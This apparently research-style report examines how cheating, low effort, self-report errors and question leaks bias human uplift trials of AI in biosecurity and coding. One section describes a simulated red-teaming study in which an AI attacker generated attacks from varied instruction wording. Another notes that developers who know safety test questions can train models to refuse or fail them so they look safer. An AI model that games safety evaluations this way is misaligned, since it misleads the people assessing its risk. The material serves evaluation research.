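Low levels of cheating reduce a trial's power more than they distort its estimate. If 15% of control participants use AI, the measured gap between the groups is still most of its true size, but the trial needs 44% more people to detect it.

Dividing the measured gap by the share of controls who kept the rules recovers the true one: 17 ÷ 0.85 = 20. This works only under certain assumptions:

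- Researchers know how many controls cheated. If the true share were 30% and they assumed 15%, they would get 16.5 points.
- Secret users benefit fully. If they got only half the benefit, perhaps because they were typing on a phone in a hurry, the control arm would score 21.5% and the correction would overshoot to 21.8 points.
- Everyone in the AI arm uses the AI. If 10% ignored it, researchers would have to divide by 0.75 instead of 0.85. This is a realistic worry, since Hong and colleagues report that total use in Active Site's AI arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word).
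- There is no spillover to the controls who kept the rules.

The corrected figure is the uplift for people who follow the rules. Random assignment puts about as many would-be cheats in the AI arm as in the control arm, and they use AI in both, so their results cancel out when the arms are compared. The figure applies to everyone only if cheats would gain about as much from AI as other people. This is a limitation for research on attackers, who may be more likely to break rules.

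The correction also can't make a weak result statistically significant, because it widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it enlarges the gap, leaving the P value unchanged. To correct a risk ratio, researchers have to work out the success rate among control participants who didn't use AI, here (23 − 6) ÷ 0.85 = 20%, and then recalculate the ratio. Dividing the original ratio by 0.85 gives the wrong answer.

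### The Active Site exit survey

Active Site asked its 76 control participants, at the end of the study or when they left, whether they had used an AI tool during it.

| Answer | Controls |
|---|---|
| Never | 65 |
| Once | 2 |
| Occasionally (up to a quarter of sessions) | 2 |
| Often | 0 |
| No data | 7 |

Of the 69 people who answered, four (about 6%) admitted using AI. If all seven who didn't answer had also used it, the share would be 14.5%, almost the same as in the example above. Correcting for that would raise the gap in cell culture from 13.6 points to about 16. It would not reveal a benefit in the main outcome, where the controls did slightly better than the AI arm, because AI use among controls can shrink a benefit towards zero but can't turn it into a loss.

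Hong and colleagues found that excluding the four controls who had used AI did not change any conclusions. It could not have changed the conclusion for the main outcome, because only five controls completed the core tasks. Even if all four had been among those five, removing them would have given a P value of about 0.20. The exclusion could have mattered for cell culture, where the reported P value was 0.059. If all four had succeeded at that task, removing them would have lowered the P value to about 0.03.

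The survey relies on people reporting their own rule-breaking. Its question also covered any use of AI "during the study", so an undergraduate who used ChatGPT for coursework might have answered yes. Active Site had blocks and tracking software on its own devices, but sessions took up only 20 hours a week. For the rest of the week, it relied on a ban on studying at home. The temptation to use AI probably grew as well, because controls became significantly more convinced between the second week and the eighth that AI would have helped them.

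Even so, heavy cheating seems unlikely. Control participants who consulted a chatbot at home had to remember the advice and carry it out at the bench, where they couldn't ask follow-up questions if the cells started dying. Contamination is a poor explanation for the trial's null result, which is much better explained by the small number of people who finished.

### What crowdworkers do

Online crowdworkers do short paid tasks from home, so they are the obvious group for testing whether participants stay away from AI when nobody enforces it. The newest and largest study is by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who also worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February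 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period.

Most of the workers (68%) had used AI at some point, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. A few such heavy users may have little effect on a large trial. In a control arm of six, like the one in Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview, one heavy user would mean a contamination rate of 17%.

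The 1% figure is probably too low for uplift trials. It covers every kind of study on the platform, including opinion surveys in which a chatbot saves little effort, and it excludes studies that took more than two hours. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and uplift trials are both. The researchers also saw only ChatGPT use, although 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. However, the figure may overstate cheating, because many of the studies may have allowed AI.

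Rates of AI use are much higher when the task suits a chatbot. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30% of Prolific workers used an LLM when asked to summarise text. Uplift trials deliberately choose tasks on which AI might make a difference, so without enforcement, their control participants may use AI at a rate closer to that of the workers summarising text than to that of the average survey-taker.

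Suspected AI use also varies by platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

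Participants' admissions are a poor guide to how many of them use AI. Xu and Malkin told all participants that their answer about AI use would not affect their pay. Across three versions of the survey on Prolific, their checks flagged five of 150 people, but none of the 150 admitted using AI. The flags can be wrong, since some people write their answers in another program and paste them in, but it would be surprising if none of the five had used AI.

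Sehgal and colleagues found a similar mismatch. In a separate sample of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 63% of the sample used ChatGPT weekly, and if those users resembled the 408 whose histories the researchers saw, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes.

Shame may not be the main reason. The researchers also asked most of the sample through a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Comparing lists with and without the sensitive statement gives an estimate for the group while protecting each person. The estimate was 14%, not significantly higher than the figure from asking directly. The 408 workers had averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, so many could have forgotten a few chats. Participants in an eight-week trial have less to remember,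 which makes Active Site's survey somewhat more believable. A list experiment would not have helped there, because with 76 people instead of about 2,000, the margin of error would grow from under five percentage points to about 23.

AI use in ordinary online studies can bias results in either direction, because people in every group may use it. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which a 10% rate of AI assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, matching the dilution formula, and another in which a 4.4% rate inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

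### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people who dislike the control condition decline to take part rather than cheat. METR (2026) describes how this spoiled its second trial of AI coding tools, which began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

More developers than before declined to join METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

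The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks for which AI helps most. METR's earlier trial had found that AI made developers 19% slower. In the new trial, AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for returning developers (95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how large it is.

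Withholding tasks before the random draw makes the result less general, but the comparison among the remaining tasks is still fair. Abandoning tasks after the draw is more damaging because it can bias that comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

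Biology novices are not used to doing cell culture with a chatbot, so they have less to give up. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment and still enrolled 153 people. But as AI becomes part of how people study and work, those willing to go without it for eight weeks may increasingly be light users. Light users assigned to the AI arm would get less out of the model, so the trial would understate what a practised user could do.

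METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. Fixed tasks are already normal in biosecurity trials. METR could also assign each developer to one condition for the whole study, but expects this to put even more people off joining.

### What each remedy catches

The people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested most of the remedies below. The assessments follow from the routes described above.

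| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked networks | AI websites and search summaries on the study's connection | Mobile data, home use, new tools not yet on the block list |
| Issued devices | Assistants built into participants' own software | A personal phone |
| Activity logs | Visits to AI sites and large pastes on the logged device | Answers read from another screen and typed in |
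| Supervision | Phones and whispered help in the room | Anything between sessions |
| Penalty-free admission | Use anywhere, including at home or by accident | People who forget, or who don't believe the promise |
| Separate scheduling | Conversations between the arms on site | Friends who meet or message elsewhere |

Participants can get around most of the technical measures by using their phones. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an online experiment that asked participants to work in full-screen mode, warned them after 30 seconds without mouse or keyboard activity, and blocked pasting from outside. The paper concedes that an "extremely sophisticated participant" could still use AI on another device, but reading from a phone while occasionally moving a mouse takes no sophistication. In a remote study, only a camera or a supervisor would do much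 to prevent this.

Blocking paste can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question. Keystroke data was missing for another 13.7%, possibly because those people had switched off the script that collected it. In an uplift trial, worthless answers from the control group would lower its score and exaggerate the benefit of AI.

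A trial could adopt two measures that cost almost nothing and may reduce AI use. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin explained why they wanted real people's opinions and asked participants to agree not to use AI. The number they flagged fell from four in 50 to none, though that could easily be chance. *When an AI Judges Your Work* reports that people used LLMs less when a human would assess their work.

Interviewees also suggested removing anyone caught cheating, but this can bias the comparison. Only controls can break the rule against using AI, so only the control arm would lose people. If the cheats were the most determined members of the group, the remaining controls would be weaker than the AI arm, and the uplift would look too large. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report a second analysis without the rule-breakers, as Active Site did.

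For a laboratory trial, the best combination is probably to give participants devices on a network that blocks AI, have a supervisor collect phones at the door, and ask participants at the end whether they used AI, with no penalty for admitting it. The question covers time outside the lab, which the other measures can't. Researchers should wait until after the last session to tell participants that there is no penalty, because announcing it earlier would remove much of the deterrent.

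### Bonuses reward cheating

A bonus for success gives participants some of a real attacker's motivation, but it also gives controls a reason to use AI secretly. With a $100 bonus and the success rates used above, doing so raises a control's expected bonus from $20 to $40. If being caught costs $200 in wages, someone who cares only about money will cheat whenever the risk of detection is below 10%. Hourly pay without a bonus, which Zhang and colleagues defend, removes this incentive but gives participants less reason to work hard.

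The reward can be large for participants. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 Argentine adults did a business task online with or without AI. The session took 21 minutes on average and paid up to about $18 in gift cards, more than 15 hours' earnings at the local minimum wage.

The researchers paid the full amount to the top third of participants, half to the middle third and nothing to the rest, ranking each person only against others in the same arm and education group. This was fair to the controls, who could not have competed with people using AI, but it did not reduce the reward for controls who cheated by using it. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations, enough to lift an average control in that education group to about the 89th percentile of their ranking if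 scores follow a bell curve. Each cheat who reached the top third would also have pushed an honest participant into a lower-paid third.

Several of Paskov's interviewees preferred to give participants incentives to follow the rules rather than rely on monitoring alone. A trial could offer both arms the same bonus for full attendance and a device log with no violations. Active Site's bonus was for completing the protocol. If that meant staying for the eight weeks, it rewarded attendance and gave controls little reason to cheat. Researchers who also want a success bonus could pay it only for work done in supervised sessions, where cheating is hardest.

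### How to find out

The most direct experiment would be to divide the controls at random, supervise one half closely, trust the other to avoid AI, and compare their scores, but it would have to be very large. If 15% of the trusted half cheated, that half would score 23% and the supervised half 20%. The trial would need about 2,900 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

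Comparing admitted with detected AI use in a single trial is more practical. Researchers would record every control participant's screen, ask them all the same question about AI use at the end, with no penalty for admitting it, and check each answer against the recording. If nearly everyone who was recorded using AI admitted it, exit surveys like Active Site's would deserve more trust. If hardly anyone did, researchers could no longer treat a low admission rate as evidence that few controls used AI. If 10% of 300 controls cheated, researchers would have about 30 cases, enough to estimate the share who admit it to within about 18 percentage points. Several trials using the same question could pool their results.

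Screen recordings would miss AI use on a phone, but the participants' work might reveal it. Models make characteristic mistakes, and a control participant who makes one that appears in no textbook or website has probably used a model. Active Site could look for such mistakes without running another trial, because it has the AI arm's transcripts and both arms' requests for DNA pieces.

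## Whether participants try, and whether their own reports show it

Participants can follow every rule of a trial and still spoil its results by not trying. Low effort can make uplift look larger or smaller, depending on which arm tries less, whereas secret AI use in the control arm nearly always makes it look smaller. Low effort is also harder to detect, because someone waiting for the session to end looks much like someone reading carefully. The easiest check is to ask participants how hard they tried, so it matters whether their answers are accurate.

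### What low effort does to the numbers

Suppose the true success rates are again 40% with AI and 20% without, and that anyone who doesn't try fails. If 30% of the people in each arm don't try, the measured rates fall to 0.7 × 40 = 28% with AI and 0.7 × 20 = 14% without. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, while the risk ratio stays at 2. If 30% of the control arm don't try but everyone in the AI arm does, the measured rates are 40% and 14%, and the trial overstates the uplift on both measures.

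| Who doesn't try | AI arm | Control arm | Gap | Risk ratio | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2.00 | 79 |
| 30% of both arms | 28% | 14% | 14 points | 2.00 | 129 |
| 30% of controls | 40% | 14% | 26 points | 2.86 | 42 |
| 30% of the AI arm | 28% | 20% | 8 points | 1.40 | 444 |

The last column again gives the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. When control participants slack off, a trial looks stronger than it is, because a significant result then takes only about half as many people. The odds ratio is less stable than the risk ratio, and it falls from 2.67 to 2.39 when both groups slack off equally.

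Low effort probably reduces scores less in the AI arm, because a bored participant can paste in the question and copy the answer, while a bored control participant has nothing to copy. Suppose 30% of both arms slacken, and those with AI keep half of their usual chance of success while those without it have none. The AI arm then scores 34% and the control arm 14%, so the gap is back to 20 points but the ratio has risen to 2.43. That ratio is too high if the study is about determined attackers. If some attackers would be half-hearted too, the help AI gives to half-hearted users is part of the danger, and the higher ratio is not necessarily a bias.

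Any correction for low effort is uncertain, because the participants who give up may be the ones who would have failed anyway, in which case their lack of effort does not change the result. Excluding everyone who looks idle is worse. AI access may itself affect who keeps trying, just as it may affect who drops out, so the comparison would no longer be randomised.

A similar calculation limits how much low effort among controls could explain. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, controls averaged 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test and people with AI averaged 27.7%, or 5.4 times as much. If controls made no real attempt at half the questions, full effort would have raised their average to about 10%, and people with AI would still have scored 2.7 times as high. Low effort could explain the whole gap only if controls gave up on about four-fifths of the questions, which is hard to believe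 of paid staff who mostly worked in person.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's first trial of AI coding tools is the best-known case of people misjudging what AI did for them. It ran from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they regularly worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI (eWeek, *Surprise*).

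According to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. If "20% faster" means a fifth less time, the developers thought the same task would have taken them nearly an hour and a half without AI.

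The measured times were also partly self-reports. Davison describes how developers recorded their screens and then reported how long they thought each task had taken. They could remember roughly when a task began and ended, and the recording could confirm it. Estimating how long the task would have taken under the other condition was much harder, because they had not done it that way.

This limits what the trial can show about effort, though it is strong evidence against asking participants how much AI helped them. "How hard did you try?" is closer to the first kind of question, since people experience their own effort, but they have a reason to overstate it when the person asking is paying them. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told Davison that the work did not fully explain the gap in perception.

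A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, questions how far the slowdown generalises. If effects vary between studies as much as they do in medical and economic trials, repeat trials could plausibly find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase. The reanalysis puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%, and suggests that this variation might explain why people report different experiences with AI. It may do so for developers in general, but variation between studies can't explain why these 16 people misjudged their own tasks.

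### What METR has found since

The slowdown was measured with tools that have since changed enormously. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, pointed towards a speedup, but many of the developers and tasks that would have shown the largest speedup were missing from it.

Becker and colleagues also consider their time records unreliable for developers who run several AI agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks while the developer reads email, it is unclear how many minutes to count toward each task. Some developers also told METR that they now attempt different kinds of tasks, chosen to suit AI. A person may be much faster at the new tasks and only slightly faster at the old ones. METR now distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and the change in the value of the work.

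Self-reports remain the easiest data to collect. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is this large, and its own 2025 trial is a good reason for doubt.

Records of output can mislead too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. A METR researcher argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents more than double an individual's productivity, which may be far less than an eightfold increase. Another note uses 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to put an upper limit on the time saved.

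METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company instead of individual tasks. Its central conclusion, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The finding further suggests that the old slowdown is out of date, but it cannot replace a trial, because a company's progress also depends on its computing power and staff numbers.

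METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, deals with several of these problems. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

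Nobody had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to refuse to take part or to make less effort out of resentment. They could not pick tasks that suited them, and they were scored on a program's running time, not on their own opinion of their work. The design also makes blinding possible in principle, unlike a comparison with no AI, because researchers can hide which model someone has.

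The drawback is that the result shows only how much the newer model adds to the older one, not how much either adds to unaided work. Comparing the two models may be more useful to a company deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the one it already sells, but it would miss a danger that the older model had already created.

### Confidence against accuracy

Zhang and colleagues collected a confidence rating with each half-hourly guess, so researchers could compare confidence with accuracy. Someone who gives 20 answers at 60% confidence and gets five right is 25% accurate, and so overconfident by 35 percentage points.

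Participants' confidence in their answers can help show whether they tried when combined with the time they spent, though not on its own. A control participant who stops after half an hour with a wrong answer and 10% confidence has probably given up. One who stops then with 90% confidence thinks they have finished, because something they read misled them. Both score zero, but if giving up is much more common among controls, the trial overstates uplift for determined people, whereas a confident mistake fairly reflects the resources that person had.

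Some of the novices seem to have rejected correct advice from the models, which is indirect evidence that the novices judged answers badly. If they did, asking them whether AI had helped on a particular question would have produced poor data.

The team also used language models to analyse participants' written responses for 28 kinds of behaviour, including deference, independence and expressed feelings. The models were not told which condition each response came from, which protects against bias in the analysis but does not correct for bias in what participants wrote. Participants who spent time daydreaming, for example, are unlikely to report it.

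### Effort in the Active Site trial

Active Site collected more evidence about effort than most trials do. Every day, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, for each task they had worked on. Hong and colleagues averaged the ratings by week.

| Average rating | Controls, week 1 | Controls, week 8 | AI arm, week 1 | AI arm, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
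| Effort | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Time pressure | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The effort ratings show no sign that participants without AI became discouraged, which was the obvious concern. By the last week, these controls reported slightly more effort than the AI arm, but the difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance, because its margin of error is at least 0.6.

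These ratings have two weaknesses. Participants rated how hard they had to work to achieve what they did, so a lower score in the AI arm could mean that the chatbot made the work easier. They also rated only the tasks they reported working on, so someone who ignored the DNA assembly task for a week left a blank rather than a low rating.

Attendance is harder to fake. Participants came to 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and a session counted only if they stayed for at least 90% of it. Twelve people in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm did not meet the standard for completing the trial, so AI access did not noticeably affect completion. But hourly pay gave participants a reason to attend even if they did not try.

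The number of attempts is better evidence of effort. The median number of attempts needed to succeed at pipetting was eight among controls and five in the AI arm. For cell culture, it was four among controls and three in the AI arm. People who attempt a pipetting exercise eight times are plainly trying. But a larger share of the AI arm started each of the later tasks, and the counts alone can't show whether controls were less willing to try or whether AI helped participants who wouldn't otherwise have known where to begin, which is a real form of uplift.

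Software tracked which applications people used and how long each window was active. The AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though use varied greatly between people. In that arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to an OpenAI or Google model. The Claude data did not include files, so some of these participants may have uploaded images to Claude.

Heavier users did not do reliably better. Each standard deviation of extra token use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success in cell culture, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since it includes a doubling of the odds. Token counts are also ambiguous, because a participant might send a hundred messages out of diligence or because the cells keep dying.

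Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success in cell culture, with 1.91 times the odds for each standard deviation increase in score. Participants took the test at the end of the study, when those who had lost interest in the laboratory work may also have put less effort into the test. The association may therefore partly reflect effort rather than ability.

Low effort in the AI arm probably did not hide a benefit as large as a doubling of the success rate. If AI would have doubled the controls' 6.6% success rate on the core tasks, about 60% of the AI arm would have had to give up to produce the observed 5.2%. There is no sign in the ratings or attendance that nearly that many did.

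The control group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the participants who had AI, and had seen its advice fail, came to think it had helped less. So participants do not always overrate AI the way METR's developers did.

### Bad advice or too little effort

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found that when people still couldn't assemble two pieces of DNA after eight weeks with a chatbot, the cause in many cases was something other than lack of effort.

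In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a bank of 17 and a suitable method before doing any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many had also ordered other fragments. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Because there were only 12 successes, the original count had made poor bench technique look like the main obstacle.

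Counting only participants who chose the right fragments raises the success rate at the bench from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). If everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. The 32% is an upper limit, because participants who chose correctly were probably also more careful at the bench. A proper estimate of uplift would also need the same count for the controls, who had to choose fragments without AI.

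The models' advice was often wrong, so at least some failures came from following it faithfully. Effort still mattered, because close study of the sequences would have revealed the right choice, and a more determined person might have checked one model's answer against another's. Prompt quality also mattered, and mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much less well than 2026 models do. As models get better at handling poor prompts, carelessness affects results less, so a trial with unmotivated participants should come closer to measuring what motivated participants could do.

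Workload ratings could not have uncovered any of this. Someone working hard on the wrong fragments reports high effort, quite truthfully.

### Ten novices under observation

Direct observation catches other things that questionnaires miss. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly gave five employees ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five the internet alone. Over about three days, each had to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Participants worked separately while staff watched.

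On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about half the time. Most of the difference came on the second day, when people had to grow a bacterial colony to the right density and switch on production of the protein. Three of the five people with AI got through that day, compared with one of the four remaining people without it. The paper gives totals after a second attempt of four successes with AI and three without, but the successes it describes in the group without AI add up to two.

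The observers' notes are more valuable than the totals. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT with video and speech kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found that interface distracting and used text instead. In the main pilot, some complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. An activity log would have counted the time they spent reading those answers as engagement.

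Observing participants also had drawbacks. When they said they were stuck, an expert offered help so that everyone would get through as much of the procedure as possible. This was sensible for a pilot meant to find out where people have trouble, but it made giving up easier. It may also have reduced the measured uplift by helping the control group more, since they got stuck more often. Being watched probably also makes people work harder, which is another reason not to treat these participants as typical.

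Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for formal significance tests to make sense in this kind of study. They prefer detailed records of each stage. They are right that ten people are too few for a significance test, but they go too far in rejecting such tests altogether. Trials use random assignment because people vary, and a larger trial can cope with that variation. Their more practical advice is to record what participants do, without guessing what they think or feel, and to split the procedure into segments so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Splitting the procedure should also help participants keep trying, because someone who fails early still has something to work for.

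### How instructions change the result

Apparent differences in effort may stem from the wording of the task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and incentives from fixed pay to prize money or an appeal to help make AI safe.

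The researchers then tested the wording by simulation. They adapted five instruction texts written for human red-teamers to three types of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

- Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between.
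- Short and long instructions did better than medium ones.
- Instructions with examples went with more success, and those with explicit definitions of harm with less.

The results on detail are the most trustworthy because the researchers varied detail deliberately. Differences in length, examples and definitions mostly came from the five original texts, which also differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell which feature was responsible.

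Boredom and resentment over pay don't affect an AI attacker. With the attacker and method held fixed, the simulation could separate the effect of the wording from that of motivation more cleanly than any study of people can. For the same reason, it can't show how people would respond. A long list of definitions might help testers focus or put them off, and a count of successful attacks wouldn't show which had happened.

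Uplift trials should give both arms the same encouragement. Zhang and colleagues encouraged people in the AI condition to use the models, and the Los Alamos team encouraged its AI group to use ChatGPT's research mode. A matching sentence urging controls to make full use of search engines and videos would be easy to add. Publishing the instructions would let readers check whether both arms were encouraged equally.

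### Comparing measures of effort

No single measure works well alone, because an unmotivated participant can satisfy most of them without much trouble.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timers | When a person stops | An idle person can leave the timer running |
| Checkpoints | Whether answers and confidence change | People can submit the same guess again |
| Activity logs | Searches, prompts and open windows | Thinking leaves no trace, and heavy use may mean trouble |
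| Observers | Idleness, confusion and mishandled equipment | Expensive, and people may work harder when watched |
| Workload ratings | How demanding the work felt | Easy work and idle people can both produce low scores |
| Randomised incentives | Whether stronger motives change results | Needs many people, and may reward rule-breaking |

In a study done on computers, timers and checkpoints give the most information about participants' effort for the work they require. If participants without AI stop earlier than those with it, report low confidence and leave their answers unchanged, there is reason to suspect that the study overstates the uplift. In a laboratory study, notebooks and the number of attempts are more useful than hours worked, and occasional observation helps to interpret them.

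Researchers can show that effort changed the result only by randomising incentives. They would offer a bonus to a random half of each arm and compare the halves. Comparing studies that paid different amounts isn't enough, because other conditions can differ too. When METR cut its pay between its two developer trials, the tools and the developers' expectations were also changing, so nobody can isolate the effect of the cut.

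Measuring whether a bonus raises success would take a large trial. Suppose that 30% of each arm don't try without a bonus, and that everybody tries with one. Average success across the two arms would rise from 21% to 30%, and the trial would need about 730 people for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. It would need about 6,300 to show that the bonus had widened the gap between the arms from 14 points to 20. Testing first whether the bonus changes behaviour would take far fewer people. About 64 with the bonus and 64 without would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in working time. If even a generous bonus left working time and attempts unchanged, low effort would become a less likely explanation for the trial's results.

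### Paid volunteers and determined attackers

Even a volunteer who tries hard all day stops when the session ends, while an attacker might work for months, spend savings on equipment and start again after every failure. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

Greater determination would raise success in both arms, so a trial with volunteers probably understates a determined person's absolute chance of success. The effect of determination on uplift is harder to predict. In Active Site's cell culture task, half the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 and half the controls by day 45, so among people who never gave up, AI might mainly save time. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, however, extra time mostly raised the scores with AI, which suggests that more persistence would widen the gap, at least over a few hours.

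Paid participants also quit tasks when they have an incentive to. METR estimates how long tasks take humans to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's paid testers had an incentive to drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and METR averaged only the times of successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the time horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes how fast they double. Uplift researchers would make a similar mistake if they compared speed only among people who finished.

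Results from volunteers are therefore more reliable for comparing how much two models help than for estimating how likely an attacker is to succeed. Both groups in a comparison have roughly the same motives, so a shortfall in effort largely cancels out, but the same shortfall makes the estimate of an attacker's success too low.

Researchers could use a harmless laboratory task to test whether paid volunteers are a good substitute for motivated attackers. They would recruit paid volunteers and people who want to learn the technique for their own reasons, such as members of a community laboratory, and randomly assign AI access within each group. Similar uplift in both groups would make it more reasonable to rely on volunteers. Researchers could also let a random half of each arm continue for eight weeks beyond the planned eight. If the controls caught up, AI would mainly be saving time on that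 task, and a determined attacker could do without it. If the controls remained stuck while the AI arm kept improving, the first eight weeks would have understated the danger.

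## Keeping test questions secret

Participants only have to stay off ChatGPT until the trial is over, but their promise not to share the test questions has no end date. Sharing them also does damage beyond the trial, because AI developers and other researchers use the same questions. People who favour trusting participants would accept the promise, while those who worry about information hazards would rather design the trial so that participants who break it can reveal little.

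### What a leak would damage

A leaked question might help someone who wants to do harm. It might also end up in training data, and a model trained on a question and its answer can score higher than its ability warrants.

The greater danger from a leak depends on the test. SecureBio kept overtly hazardous material out of the Virology Capabilities Test, so a leak would mainly spoil it as a measurement. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more sensitive because it covers practical work with the pathogens that an expert panel considered most worrying.

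An inflated score on a safety test makes a model look more dangerous than it is. This matters because results on the virology test have influenced companies' decisions to add safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times. A company that could blame a high score on leaked questions would also have an excuse to ignore a real warning. In an uplift trial, answers the model had memorised would raise the AI arm's scores and exaggerate the uplift.

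Leaks can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to refuse them or get them wrong. SecureBio therefore gives companies only summary scores.

Models are often trained on the test questions of ordinary benchmarks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and others that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. It also cites Schaeffer and others (2026), who found that the resulting inflation in scores grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

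### Sixty questions out of 322

The trial by Zhang and colleagues used 60 of the virology test's 322 questions (18.6%) and left out the other 262. Each question went to two of the ten participants, so each participant saw an average of 12.

Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of leaking everything they saw, independently of the others.

1. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 60%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 40%.
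2. A question stays secret only if both people who saw it keep quiet. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so each question has a 9.75% chance of escaping.
3. On average, 60 × 0.0975 = 5.9 questions escape, or 1.8% of the whole test.

| Chance that a participant leaks | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of questions lost | Share of the test |
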